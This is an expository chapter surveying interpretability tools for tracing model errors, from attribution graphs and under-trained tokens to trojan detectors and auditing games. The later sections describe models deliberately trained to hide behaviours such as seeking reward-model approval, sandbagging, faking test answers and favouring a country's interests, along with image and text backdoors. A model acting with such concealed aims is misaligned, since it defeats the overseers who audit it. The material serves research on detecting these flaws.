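Patching tests one suspect at a time, and an attribution graph suggests which suspects to test. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. (These graphs connect features inside the model, unlike the graphs of the same name that trace influence through the text of a long answer.)

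Each layer of a language model has attention heads and an MLP, which processes each token separately. MLP units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a substitute that is easier to interpret.

1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses a few features out of many, in this case 30 million. But it learns to reproduce what the MLPs do to the activations, and a feature in one layer can contribute directly to all later layers.
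2. They ran the original model on a prompt and copied its attention patterns into the substitute. Wherever the substitute's activations differed from the original's, they added an "error node" to make up the difference.
3. They calculated how much each active feature, error node and input token contributed to every later feature and to the output. With the attention patterns fixed, these contributions simply add up.
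4. They removed the features and connections that contributed little.
5. They named the remaining features after the texts that activate them, and grouped those with similar meanings by hand.

Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives an input of 1.2 from "Texas" features, 0.9 from "say a capital" features, 0.1 directly from "Dallas" features and 0.3 from error nodes. Its total input is 2.5, but nobody can interpret the 12% that comes from error nodes.

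In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin", so the model apparently used two-step reasoning and a shortcut at once.

The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed the features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and made the model name other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is a more precise kind of patch because it replaces only the features for the state.

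Lindsey and colleagues chose the names and groups before they measured these effects, which makes the results more convincing. But some of their checks could not have failed. Their method holds activations at set values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer always match the graph. The researchers therefore treat changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence.

Other researchers can now make the same kind of graph with *circuit-tracer*, a program for models that have trained transcoders. Neuronpedia presents replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

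### Why 9.11 seemed larger than 9.8

In 2024, several language models wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.8. Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for inspecting AI systems, traced the error in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. For this work, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model to write a short description of every neuron (a single unit) in Llama. The descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. Transluce's interface groups the neurons active on a prompt by their descriptions and lets a user suppress them.

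On the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the active groups included neurons tied to dates and to Bible verses. Either association could lead to the error, because September 11 comes after September 8 and verse 11 of a chapter comes after verse 8. When Transluce suppressed such neurons, the model gave the right answer.

The experiment is good evidence that these neurons contribute to the error, but weaker evidence that they represent Bible verses specifically. Version 9.11 of a program also comes after version 9.8, and so does section 9.11 of a manual. A neuron that responds to any numbering of this kind might get the description "Bible verses" because the texts that activate it most strongly happen to be biblical. Suppressing the neuron would correct the error whether it responds only to Bible verses or to this kind of numbering in general.

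The two explanations predict different results for other numbers. No book of the Bible has a chapter 0 and no month is numbered 0, but programs often have versions 0.8 and 0.11. The model should do better on 0.8 and 0.11 than on 9.8 and 9.11 if verses or dates cause the error, and about equally badly on both pairs if it learned a general habit from numbered lists.

Llama 3.1 8B is a small model by current standards. Today's leading models can do far harder mathematics, so this error is probably mostly of historical interest, although some small models may still make it.

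### Invented facts about half-familiar names

Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, because it could find no record of him. But when Lindsey and colleagues gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". A model trained to continue text will guess a plausible sport, so the researchers looked for what stops it from guessing in a chat.

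"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format itself activates. Claude therefore declines to answer unless something suppresses these features. A second group, which responds to unfamiliar names, makes it more likely to decline. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both groups, and Claude answers "basketball".

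| Prompt | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activated "known answer" features | Claude named a seemingly random sport |
| Jordan's sport | Suppressed "known answer" features | Claude sometimes replied with words that suggest uncertainty |
| Jordan's sport | Activated "unknown name" features | Claude did not decline |

The third result contradicted the researchers' expectations. They also had to change the features by large amounts, relative to the features' normal activity, to get interesting effects. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

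The same features help explain a real error. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their own team, Claude said it could not name a paper with confidence. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none of the ones the researchers had identified were active for Batson. Claude eventually declined to answer the Karpathy prompt when they strongly suppressed these features, and it made up an answer to the Batson prompt when they activated them.

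Claude probably answered because its features for a familiar name switched off its default of not answering, even though it could not recall a paper by Karpathy. It chose a famous deep-learning paper because that is a reasonable guess for a deep-learning researcher.

Suppressing the features also makes Claude less willing to answer the Jordan prompt correctly, so it is not a way to repair the error. The experiment therefore shows that the features affect whether Claude answers, but it can't show that they were too active for Karpathy. To test that, researchers would need to check whether stronger "known entity" activity predicts more invented answers across many half-familiar names.

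Ferrando and colleagues found features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2 2B, using English prompts. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the experiments beyond English. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and changing the features affected this wrong answer in the same way as right ones. This suggests the features reflect how familiar a name is, regardless of whether the model's facts about it are true. Changing the Arabic features at three times the normal strength or more made German, Spanish, Polish and Dutch words appear. Large changes can evidently disturb much more than the intended feature, so they are weaker evidence about what the model does normally.

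Newer models still invent facts. Lindsey and colleagues studied only one model, so their results don't show whether the same mechanism causes this in other models.

### Tokens that training left out

Some strings make a language model fail because they hardly ever appeared in its training data. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp". A model given such a string may be unable to repeat it, and may produce unrelated or garbled text instead. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a way to find these strings from a model's parameters.

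A program called a tokenizer divides text into tokens before the model processes it. Developers usually build the tokenizer before training the model, using a smaller collection of text. The most common method starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces that often occur together. A username that appears thousands of times in the tokenizer's data can become a single token. If that username hardly appears in the model's training data, the model never learns how to use the token.

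One document can be enough to create such a token. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a model for program code, to a single file that repeated a passage of placeholder Latin text. Merging short tokens into longer ones can also leave the short ones almost unused. GPT-2's tokenizer has a token for "TheNitrome" because "TheNitromeFan" was built from it, but the longer token is almost always used instead.

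The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Weight decay shrinks these numbers slightly at every training step, and only tokens that appear in the training text receive updates that counteract it. The embedding of a token that never appears therefore shrinks towards zero. Without weight decay, it stays near its starting value, which is usually small. The magnitude of an embedding therefore suggests how much training the token has had.

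Some models use the same embeddings to read tokens and to score possible next tokens, and for these Land and Bartolo used a different measure. At every step, training lowers the scores of tokens that are not the right answer. Tokens that are never the right answer all receive similar updates, so their embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction. If u is the average embedding of some tokens known to be unused, the distance for token i is

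1 − (eᵢ · u) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖u‖),

where eᵢ is its embedding. A small distance means that the token has probably had little training.

To confirm the results, the researchers took the most suspicious 2% of tokens and asked the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1%, even with prompts that make ordinary tokens very likely. For OLMo, whose training data are public, they could also test all 49,575 tokens, and found 191 under-trained ones, compared with 175 in the top 2% alone. The measures also correlated closely with how often each token occurs in OLMo's training data.

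Every model that Land and Bartolo tested had under-trained tokens, typically 0.1–1% of its vocabulary. The counts support their explanation that training a tokenizer and a model on different data produces such tokens. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same data, had only 10 confirmed cases. OLMo used that tokenizer with different training data and had more than 170. Similarly, GPT-2 XL had 67, and GPT-J, which reused GPT-2's tokenizer, had 200, including "SolidGoldMagikarp".

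This error is the best explained of the three, because the researchers predicted failures from the model's parameters and then checked those predictions against both its behaviour and its training data. Their work explains why the model can't repeat a token, but not why it produces the particular nonsense it does.

Developers can remove known under-trained tokens by changing the tokenizer. Land and Bartolo found strings that caused trouble in Claude 2.1, but none of them did so in the Claude 3 models, which probably use a different tokenizer. However, GPT-4o's new tokenizer introduced new under-trained tokens, some apparently from Chinese advertisements. These tests date from 2024, so they don't show how common the problem is today. Any newer model whose tokenizer and training data don't match could have its own under-trained tokens.

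### Predicting failures from the angles between concepts

A single badly trained token can cause errors, but a model can also handle two concepts separately and fail when they are combined. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tried to predict such failures without running the model on the combination. For example, a developer who can't afford to translate every question into Russian could use these predictions to start with the topics on which the model is most likely to fail in Russian.

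Their prediction rests on superposition, although overlapping directions don't have to cause errors. If only a few features are active at once, a perfect decoder could recover each one exactly. But noise causes more trouble when the directions are closer together. For two directions with a cosine of c, separating them exactly multiplies the effect of random noise by

1 / √(1 − c²),

which is about 1.005 when c is 0.1 and 1.67 when c is 0.8. Lu and colleagues suppose that real models decode imperfectly, and therefore make more errors when they combine concepts whose directions are close.

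They call their measure compositional interference. For n directions a₁ to aₙ, it is

CI = max over i of (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|,

where the sum runs over every direction except aᵢ. In words, the formula averages each direction's overlap with the others and takes the worst result. The average divides by n, although there are only n − 1 overlaps, so two concepts with a cosine of 0.1 get 0.05 and two with a cosine of 0.8 get 0.4. With three concepts, one cosine of 0.8 and two of 0.1 give (0.8 + 0.1)/3 = 0.3. Three cosines of 0.5 give 0.33, so several moderate overlaps can count for more than one large one.

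The researchers tested the measure on three tasks:

- SCAN is an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice", which a network has to turn into a sequence of actions. Lu and colleagues trained small networks on 4% to 80% of the distinct commands and tested them on new ones. They averaged the activations for each word, such as "jump", over many commands to get its direction.
- Two-step questions ask, for example, for the birth year of the author of *1984*. The directions came from the model's activations on the two separate questions, "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell". The test used only cases where the model answered both of these correctly.
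- Multilingual recall asks for facts in ten languages other than English. The researchers took one direction from the English version of the question and a set of directions from ordinary text in the target language.

They then ranked the test questions from most to least interference and measured how well the ranking put wrong answers first. Their score resembles the average precision that researchers used for the horse pictures, with wrong answers in place of horses. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random order scores about the share of answers that are wrong.

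| Test | Random order | Ranked by interference |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 12 dimensions, 4% of commands | 0.297 | 0.459 |
| SCAN, 8 dimensions, 8% of commands | 0.532 | 0.572 |
| SCAN, 64 dimensions, 8% of commands | 0.043 | 0.146 |
| Two-step questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-step questions, OLMo 7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Two-step questions, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
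| Facts in Korean, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Facts in Chinese, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

The ranking beat a random order for all ten languages on Llama 3.2 3B. On two other models, it did so in 19 of 20 cases, and in 18 of them the difference was statistically significant. The exception was Chinese on Qwen2.5, which was trained on a lot of Chinese data. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model may store facts directly in Chinese, without going through English. That is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result and didn't test it.

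On two-step questions, the correlation between interference and a correct answer was −0.21 for Llama 3.2 3B, a real but modest effect that accounts for about 4% of the variation from question to question. Accuracy follows interference much more closely when both are averaged over large groups of questions, because averaging hides the differences within each group. The measure could therefore help a developer choose which thousand questions to write, but it is a weak predictor of whether the model will answer any single question correctly.

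The interference measure also depends on how the researchers prepare the activations. Prompts of the same type have similar activations whatever concepts they contain, so Lu and colleagues first subtracted the average for each type. Without this step, the score for Llama's two-step questions fell to 0.778, slightly below the score for a random order, and the correlation between interference and accuracy changed from negative to +0.178. Some types of question had both higher interference and higher accuracy than others, which hid the link between higher interference and lower accuracy within each type. The correction is reasonable, but someone applying the measure to a new task would have to choose the right correction before seeing any errors.

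The researchers used SCAN to test other explanations. Longer commands are harder and contain more concepts, but the relation between interference and errors mostly held among commands with the same number of concepts. It was weaker for commands with only two concepts, where errors often came from confusing operators, such as jumping three times for "jump twice". In 11 of 13 settings, interference predicted errors better than two simpler measures: how often the words appeared in training and how often they appeared together.

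A further experiment tested whether each network's own directions matter. The researchers compared 75 networks trained on the same data and differing only in their random seeds. For each network, they ranked the commands using its own directions and using those of each of the other 74. Of the 75 rankings, the network's own came 42nd from the bottom on average, where chance would give 38th, a small but statistically significant difference. Most of what the measure captures seems to come from the data that all the networks shared.

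Predictions for whole topics, such as national capitals in Japanese, were less reliable. On held-out facts, the association between higher interference and lower accuracy was statistically significant in only five of the ten languages. Japanese, the paper's main example, was not one of them.

For OLMo and Qwen2.5, the two-step questions at the top of the ranking were not the hardest, so a developer with a small budget who tested only those could miss harder ones. Lu and colleagues think that very similar concepts may sometimes reinforce each other. They also note that they used one simple measure and didn't study reasoning models, in which interference might build up over many steps.

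For the language models, the paper compares the ranking only with a random order and with other ways of combining the same cosines. A simpler predictor, such as how obscure the names in a question are, might work as well. The researchers also never changed the angles in a language model to see whether its errors went away. A third factor, such as scarce training data on a topic, could both push directions together and make questions hard. Retraining a model with a penalty on overlapping directions, as Miller and colleagues did with Gemma, would directly test whether the overlap causes the errors.

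### How much of an error a trace explains

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so if a model makes an error because it attends to the wrong word in the prompt, a graph can show the consequences but not why the model attended to that word.

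Correcting a model's error by suppressing neurons can make a partial explanation of the error look complete. In a comment on *introducing transluce a letter from the founders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a user described asking Llama how many times the letter r appears in "berry" and getting the answer zero. Transluce's interface showed active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, which the user connected with "Rs", the abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed these neurons, Llama correctly answered two.

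The story is neat, and it may be right, but the comment reports only one word and no comparison. Almost any disturbance might have changed such a shaky answer. On a question with two possible answers, such as whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger, a disturbance that simply scrambled the model's choice would repair the error half the time. A few more runs would make the rupee story much stronger or rule it out:

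- Suppress the same number of other neurons that are equally active. If Llama still answers two, the rupee neurons are nothing special.
- Ask about r in other words, and about letters that have nothing to do with money. The story predicts that suppression helps with "rs" and does little for "ts".
- Leave the neurons alone and change the question to "How many times does the letter r appear in berry?", which doesn't contain "rs". If rupees caused the error, it should become less common.
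- Check questions that Llama already answered correctly, in case the repair damages them.

The third test needs no access to the model's activations. A trace is most useful when it leads to this kind of prediction, which can fail on inputs the researcher has not yet tried. Newer tools, such as natural-language autoencoders, describe activations in whole sentences, so people can now produce explanations much faster than they can test them.

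A trace that reveals nothing suspicious is also only weak evidence that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss the computation that matters for safety.

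## Measuring whether explanation tools find real flaws

Nobody knows for certain why Llama counted no r's in "berry", so researchers can't judge whether the rupee explanation is correct. To measure how often a tool leads people to the true cause, they need flaws they already understand, so they usually train one into a model themselves. They then give the model and the tool to people who don't know what the flaw is, and count how often they find it.

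The number of flaws people find with a tool means little unless it is compared with the number the same people find without it. If they find a planted flaw 60% of the time with the tool and 55% of the time by typing questions into the model, the tool adds only five percentage points. This gain is called the tool's uplift.

### Twelve trojans in an image classifier

In image classifiers, the planted flaw is usually a trojan, which makes the network give a chosen wrong output when an image contains a chosen trigger. For example, researchers might paste a green star onto a few training photographs of wallets, relabel them "orangutan", and train the network a little further. Ordinary test photographs contain no green stars, so test accuracy doesn't reveal the trojan. A test set can miss natural flaws in the same way, but with a trojan the researchers already know what the flaw is.

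Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans of three types in ResNet-50.

| Type | Trigger | Example | How often the four trojans worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted anywhere in the photograph | Smiley face gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole photograph redrawn in a certain texture | Elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
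| Natural feature | An object that was already in the photograph | Fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style trojans worked on any photograph, and the other half worked only on photographs of one class. To make the green star trigger work only on wallets, the researchers also added the star to other photographs without changing their labels. Planting the trojans lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.9 percentage points.

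The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on an easy task, using photographs that already contained a patch. They measured how closely each method's map matched the patch's position. Most methods did little better, if at all, than an edge detector that doesn't use the network. Even a perfect map would have added little, because someone who sees the network label a wallet with a green star "orangutan" can guess the cause without a map. Finding the star is difficult when none of the available photographs contains it.

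Feature synthesis doesn't need such photographs, since it generates pictures from the network itself. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods:

- TABOR, a trojan detector that searches for a small trigger;
- four versions of feature visualisation;
- patches made by optimising pixels directly;
- patches made through an image generator, the 2021 method that turned up the traffic light and the fly.

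The researchers added two methods of their own. One retrains the generator to produce a family of patches, and the other, SNAFUE, pastes in natural images. For each trojan, they made 100 pictures with each method and kept the ten that scored best.

They then surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each method and 100 who saw the pictures from all nine. Each person used the pictures to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time overall. The best were the two generator methods, SNAFUE, and one version of feature visualisation aimed at the class score. TABOR and another version of feature visualisation did worst. Visualising hidden units linked to the class helped less than visualising the class score. No method helped people recognise the style trojans. People who saw all nine sets of pictures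 did best, although their lead was not statistically significant.

The researchers also let CLIP take the survey, hoping to replace the people, but it did worse than they had.

A person debugging a real network doesn't get a list of eight candidates, so these scores overstate how well the tools would work in practice. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than natural flaws. They also say it is unclear how strongly a poor score counts against a tool.

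### TrojAI

The people in that survey knew a trojan existed and had to name its trigger, but an organisation that downloads a model from the internet first has to find out whether it contains a trojan. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started the TrojAI programme in 2020. The programme paid teams to build trojan detectors and tested the detectors on models withheld from the teams. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

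The teams developed two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a trojan become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion starts from a wrong output and searches for the trigger that causes it. It needs much more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

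Some models had "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that nobody planted, such as a link between cows and grass. An attacker can exploit them much like a deliberate trigger. They also make detectors hard to score. If a detector flags a supposedly clean model because grass reliably produces the label "cow", the benchmark counts this as a false alarm, even though the detector has found a real flaw. Reese and colleagues conclude that some of the programme's methods can also help find and fix ordinary safety flaws.

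Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt them. Nobody found a way to remove a trojan and be sure that none of it remained. The report calls the older detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible texts to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

A defender can avoid that search by checking each input as it arrives. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, had language models classify texts and give a short reason for each label. They flagged reasons that shared unusually few words or phrases with the text. Across two models, five datasets and four kinds of attack, this separated triggered texts from clean ones better than every method they compared it with. But an attacker who also trains the model to give well-grounded reasons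 can evade the check, and a more elaborate version only partly prevented this.

### Auditing games

Many flaws that worry language-model developers are general tendencies with no single trigger, such as flattering users or favouring one country. In 2025, Marks and colleagues planted such a flaw by training a model to seek high scores from the reward models that grade its answers during training, and to conceal this aim. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

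Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques the teams used, so the result doesn't measure how much any single tool contributed. In another game that year, Taylor and colleagues planted sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) in some models, and black-box access was not enough to identify them.

Auditing games are hard to repeat because skilled auditors are scarce, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again with a different tool. A language model used as an auditor can be run again with each tool, with no memory of earlier attempts.

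### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers. Another faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers, and a third subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions.

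The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other set on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder version of this training used only examples of replies that did not reveal the behaviour, while the tougher version also penalised replies that did. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them, this produced 56 models.

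The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target, set the target's instructions and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times for each combination of target and tool.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
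| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In text completion, the target continues raw text without the usual chat format. With the second tool, the target writes what a user might say. In prefilling, the auditor supplies the first words of the target's reply. None of these tools helped when Haiku had to think of the inputs itself, but they helped a great deal when another language model wrote a varied set of inputs and returned all the results together.

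Five white-box tools read or changed the activations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. The logit lens reads a middle layer as if it were the last one and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. With the milder concealment, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models but made almost no difference on conversation-trained models. With the tougher concealment, they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 percentage points on both kinds of model.

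The black-box lead also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Text completion found it in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents about their own behaviour, perhaps because these models write similar documents when given raw text to continue. On conversation-trained models with the tougher concealment, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. The ranking may reflect these 56 models more than a general difference between black-box and white-box tools.

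### Why good tools helped the agent less

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools using a quicker test of whether a tool's output contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help Haiku. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three reasons for it.

Haiku often didn't use the tool, or used it badly. It never called plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it prefilled replies, it often chose words the target would probably have generated anyway.

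Noisy tools also distracted Haiku from better ideas. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and Haiku followed up these false confessions. When it read the Petri summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as without them. It became better at spotting a model that deferred to users (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but worse at spotting one that cared strongly about animals (37 of 64, down from 60).

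Finally, an auditor can have useful evidence and still fail to form the right hypothesis. For the model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Haiku responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for faked answers. A stronger auditor might have made the connection, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect some of the gap to close as agents improve.

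White-box tools sometimes helped find a flaw that plain chat usually missed. One document-trained model with the milder concealment was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. Plain chat found this in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders found it in 8, because they showed features for AI governance that Haiku used to decide what to ask about. Activation oracles found it in 14. Two of the black-box tools with generated prompts found it in 15, so even this flaw could be found without looking inside the model.

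None of the white-box tools helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers. Three of the five (sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles) read activations from 50 general prompts, and those activations may have held little trace of a behaviour that depends on who the user is. When the model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and Haiku then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

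### Activation oracles

An auditor who has a list of active features still has to work out what they mean together. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built theirs from copies of the models they wanted to study.

To ask a question, the user first runs the target model on some text and saves its activations. The question to the oracle then contains one placeholder token for each saved list of activations v. Early in the oracle's computation, a program changes the oracle's own activations h at that placeholder to

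h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

The second term has the same direction as v and the same length as h. If h has length 10 and v has length 4, the program multiplies v by 2.5 before adding it, so activations from different layers are all added at a suitable size.

The oracle learned three tasks from about a million examples. It answered questions about a model's hidden instructions, such as what tone to use, and yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. It also predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the activations it received, and any text can supply examples for this task.

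Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracle on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one group of 20, each model gives hints about a word, such as "moon", but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On a task with hidden instructions written in code, it scored 59% against 52%. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks.

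The oracle was never trained on activations from a model with a planted secret, so this is impressive generalisation, but the oracle still gets the secret word wrong almost four times in five. It also answers even when it has little evidence, because it was never trained to express doubt, and its answers don't show which part of the activations they came from.

### Natural-language autoencoders

Activation oracles answer questions that the user thought to ask, whereas a natural-language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, describes an activation without needing a question. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that it consists of two language models. The first turns an activation into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so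 nobody has to write correct descriptions for them to learn from.

This reward doesn't require the description to be true. If the first model always mentions a Russian poem when it meets a certain pattern of activations, the second can learn to link "Russian poem" with that pattern, even if the text contains no poem. The descriptions include false claims about the text, and *From Correlation to Cause* reports that more training doesn't make these claims rarer. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training went on, descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but contained more unsupported details.

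Chen attributes part of the problem to rewarding a single best guess. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often. Another fits 0 half the time, and −1.41 and 1.41 a quarter of the time each. The best single guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so both descriptions earn the same reward. Chen's alternative predicts the whole range of activations that a description fits. In tests on three families of models, it kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in false details.

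More training can also make explanation tools less useful to auditors. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the tools' descriptions reveal knowledge a model hasn't stated, show that a hint misled it, or show that it made something up without saying so. Scores on every test improved early in training, but some fell again as training continued.

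### Errors that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) tests three of these tools on behaviour that arose without any planting. Its pipeline, CHIVE, finds the behaviour and its likely cause in four steps:

1. Run the target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
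3. Let an investigating agent make around 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, one experiment at a time, and measure how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and then adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. The agent tested whether the parameter names caused the error, since "max" and "min" suggest the ends of a range. When it renamed them "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

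The explanation may still be incomplete, so the researchers scored tools only on the measured effects of edits. They turned each experiment into a claim that a given edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 points. They used only edits that had moved the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15, so that each claim was clearly true or false. A language model read the original conversation and the claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It then repeated the task with up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

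The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The scores are AUCs, the measure DeGrave and colleagues used for COVID-19 detectors, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Model making the predictions | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
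| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped Gemini, and two clearly made it worse. The result held for a second target model and for different numbers of tool calls. The researchers also had another model spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help.

The tools did change the predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit wouldn't matter. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did.

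In one example, an autoencoder's descriptions misled Opus. A user asked what goals streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for a different function, and changing the default stopped Gemma from choosing it. But "xqc" is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, so Opus concluded that the default didn't matter. Without the tool, Opus had noticed where the name came from and leaned toward the correct explanation.

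The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit changed, but they almost never connected the two. A judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for 3 of the 479 true claims it checked. Less explicit clues mostly repeated what a reader could already see in the conversation.

### Read-only access and a proxy task

The predictor wasn't allowed to change the prompt or the activations. Changing the prompt would run the experiment whose result it had to predict, and changing the activations would come close to doing so. This ruled out activation patching and steering, which Lindsey and colleagues relied on to check their graphs. The null result therefore covers only tools that read activations, and tools that change them may still be useful. Nobody knows the best possible score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without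 running the experiment.

The task is also a stand-in. Anyone who can run Gemma can rename the parameters and see what happens, so predicting the result has no practical value. Developers most need these tools when they can't run such a check, for example to learn whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test but didn't say so. *Would this change your answer?* argues that failure on checkable cases is a bad sign for uncheckable ones. That seems right, but the researchers kept only behaviours with a clear cause in the prompt, and these may be the cases where a careful reader least needs a tool.

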